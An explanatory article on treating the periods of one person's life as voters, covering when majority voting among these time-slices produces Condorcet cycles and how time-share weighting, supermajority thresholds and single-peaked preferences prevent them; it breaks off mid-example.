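# Majority voting among a person's successive selves: when it cycles and when gradual change prevents it

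## Treating the periods of one life as voters

People's preferences change over their lives. A would-be musician comes to care more about physics than music, and a saver who planned to give part of a pension to charity decides at retirement to give the money to the children instead. Such changes make it hard to say what a person wants overall, rather than at a particular time. This matters in practice because careers, contracts and pensions often outlast the preferences that led to them. Pettigrew (2018) discusses both cases in *Choosing for Changing Selves* and asks whether such a person's decisions should be guided by present values, future values, the most enduring values, or some mixture.

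One way to determine a person's overall preference is to treat each period of their life as a voter, compare the options two at a time, and take the option most periods favour in each comparison. The method needs only rankings, so nobody has to measure how strongly the person wanted something at thirty-five, and it gives no period special authority. Its weakness is that the majorities can form a cycle, in which most periods favour A over B, most favour B over C, and most favour C over A.

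### Terms, and a cycle among three voters

A *preference order* ranks all the options from best to worst; "abc" means that a comes first, b second and c third. A *time-slice*, or slice, is a person during one period of life, with one complete preference order. The slices are the voters. A slice's *share* is the fraction of the relevant span of life that it takes up, and an order's share is the combined share of all slices with that order. Shares serve as voting weights, so option a *beats* option b when the slices that rank a above b make up more than half of the span. The *majority relation* is the set of these results for every pair of options.

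A relation is *transitive* if, whenever a beats b and b beats c, a also beats c. Each slice's own order is transitive, but the majority relation may not be. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option. A *majority cycle*, or Condorcet cycle, is a circle of majority wins, such as a beating b, b beating c, and c beating a. The Condorcet winner and Condorcet cycle are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who analysed majority decisions in an essay of 1785.

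Suppose a person has one free evening a week and can spend it singing in a choir (a), learning a language (b) or playing chess (c). The person's order changes from decade to decade:

| Decade | Order | a or b? | b or c? | c or a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirties | abc | a | b | a |
| Forties | bca | b | b | c |
| Fifties | cab | a | c | c |
| Majority | none | a | b | c |

The choir beats the language, the language beats chess, and chess beats the choir, each by two decades to one. Whichever pursuit the person chooses, there is another they prefer in two of the three decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* illustrates the problem with the same three orders, held by three people instead of in three decades. The orders are rotations of one another, since moving the top option of abc to the bottom gives bca, and doing so again gives cab.

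### How special a cycle is

There are six ways to rank three options, so three slices of a life can rank them in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, which social choice theorists call profiles. In *Counting Condorcet* (2022), Embar and Zeilberger found that 12 of these profiles, or about 5.6%, produce a cycle when the slices have equal votes.

The number is so small because a cycle requires each slice to hold a different order. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Each of these three comparisons needs at least two votes, so the slices must supply at least six votes in total. No slice can supply three, since its own order would then be a cycle. Each slice must therefore supply exactly two, and each must reject a different comparison, or one of the three would fail. The order that rejects only "c over a" is abc, the order that rejects only "a over b" is bca, and the order that rejects only "b over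 c" is cab. The slices must hold these three orders, one each, and there are six ways to assign them. The cycle in the opposite direction requires acb, cba and bac, which gives six more.

The 5.6% would be the probability of a cycle only if each slice drew its order independently, with all six orders equally likely. On that assumption, the chance rises with the number of voters, to about 8.7% for 199 voters, and approaches a limit just under 8.8%. But the slices of a life are not independent, since a person at forty usually resembles the same person at thirty-nine. Embar and Zeilberger also consider orders with unequal chances. If one order has a chance of 3/8 and the other five have 1/8 each, a cycle occurs about 1.7% of the time among 59 voters and 0.9% of the time among 79, and the chance keeps falling towards zero. If the rotated orders are more likely, the chance can instead rise towards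 certainty. Whether a given person's slices produce a cycle therefore depends almost entirely on which orders the person passes through and for how long.

### Why time is the weight

A life has no natural division into thirds, so whoever counts the votes has to choose the periods. Suppose someone splits the thirties in the example into ten separate years, leaves the forties and fifties whole, and gives each period one vote. The cycle disappears even though nothing about the person has changed, because there are now twelve voters and ten of them have the order abc. The choir beats the language by 11 votes to 1, the language beats chess by 11 to 1, and the choir beats chess by 10 to 2.

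Weighting each period's vote by its share of the span removes this fault. When the thirties are split into years, each year has a share of 1/30, and the ten together have 1/3, the same as the decade had as a single period. Every comparison comes out as before, however the span is divided, because the shares of the pieces always add up to the share of the whole.

Using shares of time also answers the worry that there is no natural limit to how finely a life can be divided into periods. *The non-democratic side of regular sets* (2020) contains a model of one person who wavers between two candidates until the moment of choice, with every earlier instant as a voter. Counting infinitely many voters makes little sense, but one can still measure how long the person favoured each candidate. Someone who favoured one candidate for forty of the sixty days gives that candidate a two-thirds share.

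Under time weights, an order held for more than half of the span decides every comparison, which rules out a cycle. A less welcome result is that ten years of drifting along count as much as ten years of hard thought. Pettigrew would give more weight to selves with a closer psychological connection to the present one. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, considers the parallel case of an engineer who ranks designs by criteria of unequal importance, and suggests that the engineer could count an important criterion more often. Time weights use duration in place of that judgement of importance. This is crude, but it leaves the person doing the counting less room to tilt the result.

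### Choices that the proposal leaves open

Majority rule cannot settle which years of a life get a vote, so someone has to decide that first. Pettigrew's Fernando can sign a binding agreement that will send 10% of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He favours it today but expects that, as a pensioner, he will prefer that the money go to his children. If only the years of retirement count, the children win. If he keeps his present view for thirty more working years and the later one for twenty years of retirement, and all fifty count, charity wins by thirty votes to twenty.

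Whether past slices should vote is more contentious. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange for anyone to decide partly on the basis of what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees. He describes Roshni, whose grandmother gave up many of her own pursuits to educate her. Roshni is undecided about university, and it seems reasonable for her to give some weight to her late grandmother's wish that she should go. Earlier selves make sacrifices too. Blandine, the former musician, could not have won her place to study physics without the schoolwork she did to support a life in music, so she may reasonably give the musician's values some weight. This argument seems right, but it only supports giving some weight to selves who gave something up. Giving every past slice a vote in proportion to its length is a much larger concession.

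Treating periods of a life as voters also requires deciding when a new slice begins. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest, and Brenda, who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and asks for a priest after a car accident on the way home. In his view, Brenda's values have changed, whereas Bill still has his old values and is yielding to temptation. If so, Brenda's last days form a separate slice and Bill's do not, although both want a priest.

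Future slices raise a different problem, because the person has to forecast them and the forecast may depend on the decision itself. Aneri is choosing between the police and a job in conservation, and she expects police work to make her value conformity more than she does now. Her later slices will probably approve of whichever job she takes. In one example, Pettigrew handles uncertainty about future selves by averaging over the possible sets of them, weighted by probability, and one could treat shares in the same way. That helps when the future is merely unknown, but it is much less clear that it helps when the choice determines which future slices get to vote.

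### Faust, Arrow and the divided person

The idea of treating one person as a group of voters grew out of Arrow's theorem. Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with three or more options, no method can turn every possible profile of voters' rankings into an overall order while meeting three modest conditions. If all voters prefer x to y, the overall order must rank x above y; no voter may dictate the result; and the overall ranking of x and y must depend only on how the voters rank those two. Pairwise majority voting meets all three conditions, as *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) points out, but for some profiles it yields a cycle instead of an order.

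Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single person in "Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker" (1986), a chapter in Jon Elster's collection *The Multiple Self*. Goethe's Faust laments that he has two souls. Someone who judges options from several standpoints must combine several rankings, as a committee does, so Arrow's result applies to them too. In *Faustian Agents* (2010), Vienneau explains that such a person generally has no single overall ranking, and that pairwise voting among the standpoints is a poor remedy because the outcome depends on which pair is voted on first. This matters to economists because their theory of rational choice commonly starts from one transitive, "all-things-considered" preference per person. Binder (2014) asks under what conditions a person with several conflicting identities could form such a preference.

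Gaertner gives the example of an engineer who ranks four designs of increasing power, a, b, c and d. From best to worst, the engineer ranks them abcd by weight, cbda by power-to-weight ratio and dabc by cost. Each ranking is sensible on its own, but a beats b, b beats d, and d beats a, each by two criteria to one.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1991) argued in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* that individual choice is no less problematic. He was challenging the common assumption among social scientists and philosophers that an individual's choices accurately reflect underlying values, and that serious problems begin with collective choice.

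### Can a person simply reconsider?

The main objection to treating periods of a life as voters is that a person, unlike a group, can think again and settle the conflict. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, describe Liza, who has many reasons for and against putting down her book to work on an essay with a co-author. They hold that we should in principle be able to make sense of what she decides. On this view, a cycle among one person's rankings means that the person has not finished deliberating. Ritxar Arlegi and Miriam Teschl, in a chapter of *Individual and Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (edited by Binder, Codognato and colleagues, 2015), add that people can punish or control each other in ways that the "selves" of one person cannot. They also repeat the economist George Loewenstein's warning that multiple selves are a metaphor.

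The objection is strong against Steedman and Krause's kind of voter, because Liza has all her reasons at once and can weigh them together. But slices from different decades do not exist at the same time. If a person reconsiders at fifty-five, the resulting preference order changes that slice's vote but not the earlier ones. Giving that order the final word would make the present slice a dictator in Arrow's sense. Pettigrew rejects this because it gives too much weight to current values. The person may also reconsider again at sixty-five.

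Reflection can sometimes end a cycle. *The Politics of the Self* describes how people keep their desires and commitments stable as a kind of politics, which they need because their temporal parts concern themselves with one another's affairs. A preference order that survives reflection lasts longer, so it takes up a larger share of the person's life and may eventually fill more than half of it, ending the cycle. Many groups lack this way out. However, it works by changing the later votes, and it does not help someone whose mind has kept changing.

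A cycle may be worse for a person than for a group. Levi (1982) quotes the economist James Buchanan, who complained that Arrow judged voting as if society were a single agent. If Buchanan was right, a group can tolerate a cycle because no single agent has the circular preference. A person has to act as one agent, so they cannot dismiss a cycle for that reason.

How often cycles arise depends on which preference orders a person's slices can hold. A *domain restriction* is a limit on these orders that keeps majority rule transitive, whatever share of the life each order occupies. Someone whose preferences stay within such a limit can rule out a cycle without knowing how long any phase of life will last.

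## The adviser with three classrooms

When a person's preference orders do not stay within such a limit, whether a cycle arises depends on the share of each order. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) opens with an example of an apparent cycle. Jim, a doctoral student, meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two meeting places. He offers each of three pairs 30 times. She chooses the alumni centre (a) over the business library (b) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (c) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She seems to prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, and Jim begins to doubt that she is rational.

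She explains that she always picks the place nearest to where she teaches that day, and she teaches in a different building each day. On Mondays she is next to the alumni centre, and her order is abc. On Wednesdays she is next to the library, which is closer to the coffee shop than to the alumni centre, so her order is bca. On Fridays she is across the street from the coffee shop, and her order is cab. Monday, Wednesday and Friday are time-slices with a share of one third each. Her order is consistent on each day, but the majority ranking across the three is circular.

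The adviser differs from a person with changing values in two ways. First, she returns to each order every week, whereas a person may pass through a phase of life only once. This doesn't affect a majority count, which depends only on the share of time each order takes up. Second, and more importantly, she never needs an overall preference, because she can meet Jim at the alumni centre on Monday and at the coffee shop on Friday. Someone choosing a pension or a career often has to make one choice for all their slices.

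### When three rotated orders form a cycle

The adviser's orders abc, bca and cab are the same *rotated orders* that produced the cycle among the choir, the language and chess. Suppose a person holds only these three, with shares p for abc, q for bca and r for cab, which add up to 1. Each comparison in the circle then has exactly one order against it:

- The share preferring a to b is p + r, or 1 − q.
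- The share preferring b to c is p + q, or 1 − r.
- The share preferring c to a is q + r, or 1 − p.

All three exceed one half, and the rotated orders therefore produce a cycle, exactly when p, q and r are all below one half. An order with a share of exactly one half causes a tie.

Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, give an example exactly on this boundary. Four voters hold the orders abc, abc, bca and cab. Since abc has half the votes, a and c tie, and no option beats a. If one of the abc voters leaves, each order has a third of the votes and the cycle appears. Similarly, leaving out some early years of a life, perhaps because the person no longer identifies with them, can create a cycle that doesn't occur when every year is counted.

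The shares need not be close to equal. Suppose that over fifty years someone holds abc for 24.5 years, bca for 24.5 years and cab for one year. They prefer a to b for 25.5 years, b to c for 49 years and c to a for 25.5 years, so the majorities form a cycle. Two of these majorities are only 51%, though, so a small error in dating the phases could remove the cycle.

If every way of dividing a life among the three rotated orders were equally likely, each order would cover at least half the life in a quarter of cases. One of them would therefore prevent a cycle in three quarters of cases, and a cycle would arise in the remaining quarter, nearly three times the rate among many independent voters who are each equally likely to hold any of the six orders.

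### When all six orders occur

Many people will also hold some of the other three orders at some time. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) describes each order by the answers to three yes-or-no questions: is a above b, is b above c, and is c above a? There are eight possible sets of answers. Three yeses or three noes would form a circle, which no consistent order can produce, and the remaining six sets are the six orders. The table also gives an imaginary person's shares.

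| Order | a above b? | b above c? | c above a? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | yes | yes | no | 30% |
| bca | no | yes | yes | 25% |
| cab | yes | no | yes | 20% |
| cba | no | no | yes | 10% |
| acb | yes | no | no | 10% |
| bac | no | yes | no | 5% |
| Share with "yes" | 60% | 60% | 55% | |

This person's majorities form a cycle. The table also leads to a general test, because each of the first three orders has an opposite among the last three: abc and cba, bca and acb, cab and bac. Opposite orders disagree on every comparison, so ten years of one cancel out ten years of the other. Subtracting the smaller share in each pair from the larger leaves 20 points of abc, 15 of bca and 15 of cab. The subtraction does not change the winner of any comparison, so the rule for rotated orders applies to the remaining shares.

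After the subtraction, there is therefore a cycle if and only if three rotated orders remain and each makes up less than half of the remainder. In the table, abc has the largest share, 20 of the remaining 50 points, so there is a cycle. If the person had held abc for 36% of the time and cba for 4%, the remainder would be 32, 15 and 15. Then abc would have more than half, and the majority relation would be abc.

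Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2003), in *General concepts of value restriction and preference majority*, credit the exact condition to earlier work by Regenwetter and Grofman, who named the two ways of avoiding a cycle. Under *net value restriction*, the subtraction does not leave three rotated orders. Under *net preference majority*, one of the remaining orders outweighs the others combined. The 2003 paper adds that, for preferences more general than complete rankings, majorities can be transitive even when neither condition holds.

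With more than three options, the test applies to each group of three. This is enough if no two options tie, because any longer majority cycle then contains a cycle of three. But a cycle does not always prevent a choice. In another example from Elkind and colleagues, six voters rank five options, and c, d and e form a cycle, but no option beats a or b.

Orders that contain no circle can produce one when combined. Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, explains this by splitting each order into two parts. An order scores +1 for each comparison in the circle that it agrees with and −1 for each that it rejects, so abc scores +1, +1 and −1. The average, 1/3, is the circular part and is the same for every comparison. The remainder, +2/3, +2/3 and −4/3, adds up to zero and outweighs the circular part in the third comparison, so abc itself has no circle. When the three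 rotated orders have equal shares, the remainders cancel out and the circular parts are left. This happens with Jim's adviser, whose choices show a lead of exactly one third in each comparison.

Zwicker calls the total of the circular scores the *spin*. He compares it with the Borda count, a points system in which he gives an option 1 point for each first place and −1 for each last place. A cycle arises when the spin is more than twice the largest Borda lead that runs against the circle. In the table the spin is 50 points, and the Borda scores are 5 for a, 0 for b and −5 for c. The only lead against the circle is a's 10-point lead over c. The spin is more than twice that lead, so there is a cycle.

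### How strong a cycle can be

The same table shows how large the majorities in a cycle can be. Every order has at most two yeses, so the three shares in the bottom row add up to at most 200%, and the smallest is at most two thirds. Jim's adviser reaches this limit. The imaginary person's shares add up to only 175%, because that person spends a quarter of the time with orders that have a single yes.

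The argument also applies to a circle of k options. An order can match at most k − 1 of the k comparisons, since matching all of them would mean ranking an option above itself. The weakest majority in the circle is therefore at most (k − 1)/k, which is 75% for four options and 90% for ten. The k rotations of a single order reach this limit when they have equal shares.

*Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* (Usiskin, 1964) shows that this bound is lower when the values of the options vary independently of one another. The limit is then 61.8% for three options, and it stays below 75% for any number of options. The adviser's distances are not independent, since a classroom near one meeting place is usually far from another. Someone whose interest in singing varies independently of their interest in chess can't have cycles as strong as hers.

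### Bob's adviser

Before his adviser explained herself, Jim considered switching to the adviser of another student, Bob. Given the same choices, Bob's adviser chose a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time and a over c 70% of the time. These majorities are transitive, but no mixture of consistent orders can produce these percentages. Any consistent order that ranks c above a must also rank b above a or c above b. Bob's adviser made each of those two choices 10% of the time, so a mixture of consistent orders could rank c above a at most 20% of the time, but Bob's adviser chose c over a 30% of the time.

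Regenwetter and colleagues express this limit as the *triangle inequality*, which they go on to use in retesting published claims of circular preferences. Write P(x, y) for the proportion of occasions on which a person chooses x over y. If every choice comes from some consistent order, then for any three options

P(a, b) + P(b, c) − P(a, c) ≤ 1.

Since P(a, c) = 1 − P(c, a), this is equivalent to the 200% limit. For Jim's adviser, 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is the maximum allowed. For Bob's, 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above it. In a circular state of mind, an adviser would agree with all three comparisons, contributing 300% instead of at most 200%. Bob's adviser would have to be in such a state at least 10% of the time to account for the excess.

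Majority cycles and inconsistent slices therefore don't imply each other. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper, makes this point and adds that, conversely, with up to five options, some mixture of consistent orders fits the choices if every group of three satisfies the triangle inequality. The full list of conditions grows to 910 inequalities for six options and 87,472 for seven.

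A mixture can fit the choices without having produced them. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, compares two imaginary people who choose between every pair once in each of 100 rounds. One is like Jim's adviser, with the order abc in 33 rounds, cab in 33 and bca in 34. The other never has a consistent order, choosing a over b, b over c and c over a in 66 rounds and the exact opposite in the other 34. Yet their totals for these three choices are almost the same, at 66, 67 and 67 for the first person and 66 each for the second. Birnbaum concludes that researchers should examine the whole set of answers in each round. Likewise, anyone who wants to treat periods of a life as voters needs a full ranking from each period, because totals for separate pairs cannot show that the voters were consistent.

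The inequality also assumes that the person faces every pair in the same mix of states. If Jim had offered the alumni centre and the coffee shop only on Fridays, his adviser would have chosen the coffee shop every time. Her totals would then have broken the inequality, even though her choices within each day were consistent.

Choices can also break the 200% limit because each one may affect the next. Trieste and Turchetti (2026), in *Condorcet Cycles, Contextuality, and the Emergence of Quantum-like Collective States*, simulated people whose every choice shifts the state of mind behind the next one. When this influence was weak, the three shares added up to no more than 200%. Once it passed about a quarter of its maximum strength, they added up to more, and no mixture of the six orders could reproduce them. Someone whose shares exceed the limit this way isn't choosing from rankings, so there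 are no time-slices to count.

### Requiring more than a simple majority

Because of the two-thirds limit, no three options can form a cycle if an option beats another only when the person prefers it more than two thirds of the time. Preventing longer cycles requires a higher threshold. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence*, show that a cycle of k options is possible exactly when the share required at each step is no higher than (k − 1)/k. At a threshold of 70%, the orders abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, each held for a quarter of the time, still form a cycle, because each option is preferred to the next 75% of the time. Ruling out every cycle among ten options requires a threshold above 90%, although 64% is enough when preferences are spread in a suitably regular way around a common centre.

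The drawback of the threshold is that it leaves many comparisons undecided. For Jim's adviser, all three pairs become undecided, which seems reasonable. But the threshold also removes results when there is no cycle. If someone holds abc for 60% of their life and cba for the other 40%, simple majority gives abc, but a two-thirds threshold leaves every pair undecided.

An undecided pair can also hide a real conflict. Suppose abc has a share of 40%, and bca and cab have 30% each. Then a beats b and b beats c, each with 70%. The person also preferred c to a 60% of the time, but that falls short of the threshold, so the pair is undecided. Since no option beats a, it looks like the natural choice, but the threshold has prevented a cycle only by ignoring the 60% majority for c over a.

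One can raise the threshold only as far as a particular case requires, instead of fixing it in advance. Bubboloni and Gori prove that the lowest threshold that leaves any option unbeaten leaves the options whose worst defeat is smallest. Choosing these options is called the minimax rule. For the imaginary person in the table, a's worst defeat is 55%, against c, whereas b and c each have a defeat of 60%, so the rule selects a. With four or more options, the rule can select the same single option even after every voter's ranking is reversed, which is an odd defect. This cannot happen with three options. The rule doesn't help Jim's adviser, because all three meeting places have the same worst defeat.

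## A working week that shortens and lengthens again

A person whose preferences can never form a cycle does not need a raised threshold. The best-known domain restriction that rules out cycles suits choices of a quantity, such as how many hours to work. Suppose a contract will fix someone's working week at 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 hours for a five-decade career. The person's ideal is 50 hours in their twenties, 40 in their thirties, 30 in their forties, 40 again in their fifties and 20 in their sixties. The table ranks all five options for each decade and compares 40 hours with each alternative.

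| Decade | Order, best to worst | 40 or 20? | 40 or 30? | 40 or 50? | 40 or 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenties | 50, 60, 40, 30, 20 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Thirties | 40, 30, 50, 20, 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Forties | 30, 20, 40, 50, 60 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Fifties | 40, 50, 30, 60, 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sixties | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Majority | | 40, by 3 to 2 | 40, by 3 to 2 | 40, by 4 to 1 | 40, by 4 to 1 |

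The 40-hour week beats every other option, so it is the Condorcet winner. It is also the median of the five ideals, which are 20, 30, 40, 40 and 50. The exact orders matter little. If the person in their forties had preferred 40 hours to 20, for instance, 40 would have beaten 20 by more. No other orders with these five ideals would be worse for 40 than those in the table, as long as the person in each decade likes a week less the further it lies from their ideal on either side.

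### Single-peaked preferences

Preferences of this kind are *single-peaked*, meaning that one can place the options on a line so that no slice ranks an option below both of its neighbours. A graph of how much a slice likes each option along that line then has only one peak. Elkind and colleagues give the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if this politician's second choice were 70% and the third 40%.

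Single-peakedness means that, of any three options, no slice ranks the middle one last. To establish this, it is enough to check that no slice ranks a week below both its neighbours. Suppose a slice ranked 40 hours below both 20 and 60. The week it liked least in that range would then lie strictly between 20 and 60, so it would rank below both its neighbours.

The condition doesn't restrict comparisons between options on opposite sides of the peak, so someone whose ideal is 30 hours may prefer 20 to 40 or 40 to 20. Even so, it permits only 16 of the 120 possible orders of five options. The lowest-ranked option must be 20 or 60, the next-lowest must be at one end of the remaining options, and so on. This leaves four choices between two options, which give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 orders.

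This also gives a quick way to learn a slice's whole order. The person compares the two ends of the line, puts the loser last, and repeats with the remaining options. Five options take four questions, whereas sorting them without using the line can take seven. Conitzer (2014), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, proves that the number of questions must grow in proportion to the number of options when only their order on the line is known. Finding the majority winner is easier because it requires only each slice's favourite. Someone may well remember how many hours they wanted to work in their thirties, even if they have forgotten how they ranked the other options.

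### Why the median ideal wins

The Scottish economist Duncan Black published the median result in 1948. He had committees in mind, and Vlek (2009) notes in *Duncan Black* that his examples of suitable questions included the legal school-leaving age. In a passage reproduced in *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*, he allows committee members to live scattered across a country and does not require them to meet. The proof also holds when the voters are slices of one life, scattered across time.

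A majority of the five decades prefers the median ideal, 40 hours, to any shorter week. At least three have ideals of 40 or more, and they prefer 40 because a shorter week would be further below their ideals. Likewise, at least three have ideals of 40 or less, and they prefer 40 to any longer week. In general, with an odd number n of equal slices, at least (n + 1)/2 have ideals at or above the median and at least (n + 1)/2 have ideals at or below it, so each group is a majority.

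When the periods differ in length, one can find the median by adding up their shares from one end of the line until the total passes one half. Suppose the person wants a 20-hour week for 16 years, 30 hours for 10, 40 for 20 and 50 for 4. The running total is 16 years at 20 hours and 26 at 30, which is more than half of the 50 years, so the 30-hour week wins. Misdating the periods by two years could make the 40-hour week win instead, but it could not produce a cycle.

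The whole majority relation is also transitive, which Elkind and colleagues prove by applying the median result repeatedly. With 40 removed, the remaining weeks still lie on a line. The favourites in the five decades are then 50, 30, 30, 50 and 20, so 30 beats the rest. With 30 removed too, the favourites are 50, 50, 20, 50 and 20, so 50 beats the rest. Of the two weeks left, 20 beats 60 by three decades to two. The majority order is 40, 30, 50, 20, 60.

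Another proof shows why a cycle is impossible. In any cycle of three options, one option, b, lies between the other two on the line. One of the others beats b, and the third option beats that one. Each of these majorities contains more than half of the slices, so at least one slice belongs to both and ranks b last, which single-peakedness forbids. The argument works whatever share each order has. It also shows why no ordering of the three meeting places on a line makes the preferences of Jim's adviser single-peaked, since each place is her last choice on one of her days.

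A voter gains nothing by exaggerating, either. If the person had claimed in their twenties to want 60 hours instead of 50, the median would still be 40. This protection is weaker within a life, because one self often reports the preferences of all the others. At sixty-five, someone who wants a 20-hour week might wrongly remember wanting 30 hours in both their thirties and their fifties. The median would then fall to 30.

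### Ties

An odd number of equal slices rules out ties. With an even number, there are two middle ideals, and every option from one to the other is unbeaten, meaning that no majority prefers another option to it. If the ideals in six decades are 20, 20, 30, 50, 50 and 60 hours, then 30, 40 and 50 are all unbeaten, although 40 was never the person's ideal. Black left such cases to the committee's chair. In a life, the present slice could act as chair. It would have much less power than a dictator, since it could choose only among the unbeaten options.

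Two options can each tie with a third without tying with each other. Suppose that for two decades a person ranks a 30-hour week first, 20 hours second and 40 hours third, and for two decades ranks 40 first, 30 second and 20 third. Then 20 ties with 40, and 40 ties with 30, yet the person prefers 30 to 20 in all four decades. Elkind and colleagues show that the strict wins are still transitive, so there is no cycle even with ties.

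### An ideal that moves back and forth

The person's ideal week gets shorter for two decades, then longer, then shorter again. These reversals don't affect the result, because a majority count ignores the order of the decades. The result would also hold if the ideal week jumped from 60 hours to 20 overnight and back a year later. It depends on the options lying on one line, with every slice's preferences single-peaked along that line. *Single-crossing*, a different restriction, orders the slices instead of the options.

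Single-peakedness is restrictive because one line must fit every slice. Any single order of five options is single-peaked on 16 of the 120 possible lines, so some line always fits a decade taken alone. If two orders are exact opposites, the only lines that fit both are the two orders themselves. Someone who once ranked the weeks from 60 down to 20 and later from 20 up to 60 therefore has single-peaked preferences only if every other slice fits the line from 20 to 60.

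### A majority order that no slice held

Over the five decades, the majority order of weekly hours is 40, 30, 50, 20, 60, which is also the person's order in their thirties. The majority order need not match any order the person has held. Elkind and colleagues give the three orders abcd, bcda and cbad, which are single-peaked on the line from a to d. If a, b, c and d are weeks of 20, 30, 40 and 50 hours, these could be a person's orders in three equal phases of a career. Majorities of two to one prefer b to a, b to c, c to a, and a to d, and b and c are preferred to d in all three phases. The majority order is therefore bcad, which the person never held.

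This happens because different slices cast the deciding vote at different stages. Among all four options, the phases' favourites are a, b and c, and the median, b, is the favourite of the phase with the order bcda. Once b and c are removed, that phase prefers d to a, but the other two outvote it.

The person never held the majority order, so it may seem odd to attribute it to them. But when there are no ties, it is always single-peaked on the same line, so they could at least have held it without a change in how the options relate to each other. Its first choice is also always the favourite of some slice. The lower places matter only if the first choice becomes unavailable. If both b and c were unavailable, the majority choice would be a over d, which the person also preferred in two of the three phases.

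### Passing gradually from one view to its opposite

Single-peakedness is not the only restriction that prevents cycles. But Puppe (2017), in *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, proves that no other will do if the permitted orders meet three conditions:

- They include two exactly opposite orders.
- One can get from one of these to the other through permitted orders, in small steps that each swap two adjacent options.
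- Every option comes first in at least one permitted order.

If majority rule is transitive for every odd number of voters with permitted orders, those orders must be single-peaked along a line given by either of the two opposite orders.

The case of three options shows why. The six orders form a ring in which each step swaps two adjacent options: abc, bac, bca, cba, cab, acb, and back to abc. The ring has only two routes from abc to cba. The route through bac and bca never puts b last, so its orders are single-peaked. The route through acb and cab never puts b first, as with all-or-nothing preferences. Adding either middle order of one route to the whole of the other completes a set of three rotated orders. For example, acb completes the set with bac and cba. Since every option must come first somewhere, only the single-peaked route remains. With more options, every group of three meets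 the same conditions, so the argument applies to each group.

Suppose someone starts out ranking the weeks 60, 50, 40, 30, 20 and gradually comes to rank them in the opposite order, and each week is their favourite at some time. If they ever rank a week below both of its neighbours, the orders they pass through can produce a majority cycle, depending on how long each order lasts. For example, there may be a phase in which 30 hours fits around school, 50 leads to promotion, and 40 does neither, so the person ranks these weeks 30, 50, 40. If they hold this order for a third of the time, 40, 30, 50 for another third, and 50, 40, 30 for the rest, then 40 beats 30, 30 beats 50, and 50 beats 40.

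Puppe (2016), in an earlier version of *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, observes that doubts about single-peakedness in a particular context also raise doubts about whether consistent majorities exist there. For a single life, only the guarantee against cycles is in doubt. A cycle may still not occur, because the phase that breaks single-peakedness is too short or because the person holds other preference orders most of the time.

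The theorem also has limits as a description of lives. Reversing a ranking of five options by swapping adjacent pairs takes at least ten swaps, and so at least eleven different orders. A record by decades shows only five orders, so it can't establish whether the change between them was gradual.

Someone whose preferences change suddenly may avoid cycles even if those preferences aren't single-peaked on any line. Suppose a and b are two jobs in the city, and c and d are two in the country. The person always prefers both city jobs to both country jobs or the reverse, but switches between these views overnight and varies the order within each pair. Any of the four jobs can come last, whereas with single-peaked preferences only the two at the ends of the line can. Yet Puppe shows that majority rule is transitive for these orders, whatever share of the person's selves holds each one. Someone whose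 views change gradually but never fully reverse can also avoid cycles without having single-peaked preferences.

### When one line is not enough

Puppe describes the evidence for single-peakedness as mixed. Some researchers argue that deliberation and repeated interaction move groups towards it, while others doubt that it holds where compromise is difficult. It is more plausible for hours of work because the options have a numerical order that everyone recognises.

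Even one-dimensional options can lie on a circle instead of a line. Someone may prefer the morning shift to the evening shift and the evening shift to the night shift, later rank them evening, night, morning, and later still night, morning, evening. These are the rotated orders, each of which follows the clock from a different starting point. A circle does not prevent majority cycles, since any pattern of majorities can arise on it.

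Branching options are less of a problem. Suppose a 40-hour week is the standard, and a 20-hour week, a 60-hour week and alternate months of leave each branch off from it. If a slice likes options less the more steps they lie from its favourite, any slice that does not rank the standard week first must rank it second. Gabrielle Demange proved in 1982 that a tree of options with such preferences always has an unbeaten option. It can be found by starting at any option and repeatedly moving to a neighbour that beats the current one. Because a tree has no loops, this must end at an option that no neighbour beats. Any slice that prefers this option to a neighbour also prefers it to everything beyond that neighbour, so no more distant option beats it either. The other options can still form a cycle, so there may be no majority ranking of all the options.

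The assumption is least realistic when options differ in several respects at once. Conitzer's example is a political candidate who is left-wing on social issues and right-wing on economic ones. Jobs can also differ in both hours and days at home. Suppose job A is 20 hours a week with no days at home, job B is 60 hours with no days at home, and job C is 40 hours with four days at home. In each of three equal phases, the person has an ideal number of hours and of days at home. A job loses one point for every ten hours of difference from the ideal and one point for every day of difference.

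| Ideal in this phase | Points lost by A | Points lost by B | Points lost by C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours, no days at home | 1 | 3 | 5 | ABC |
| 60 hours, two days at home | 6 | 2 | 4 | BCA |
| 30 hours, three days at home | 4 | 6 | 2 | CAB |

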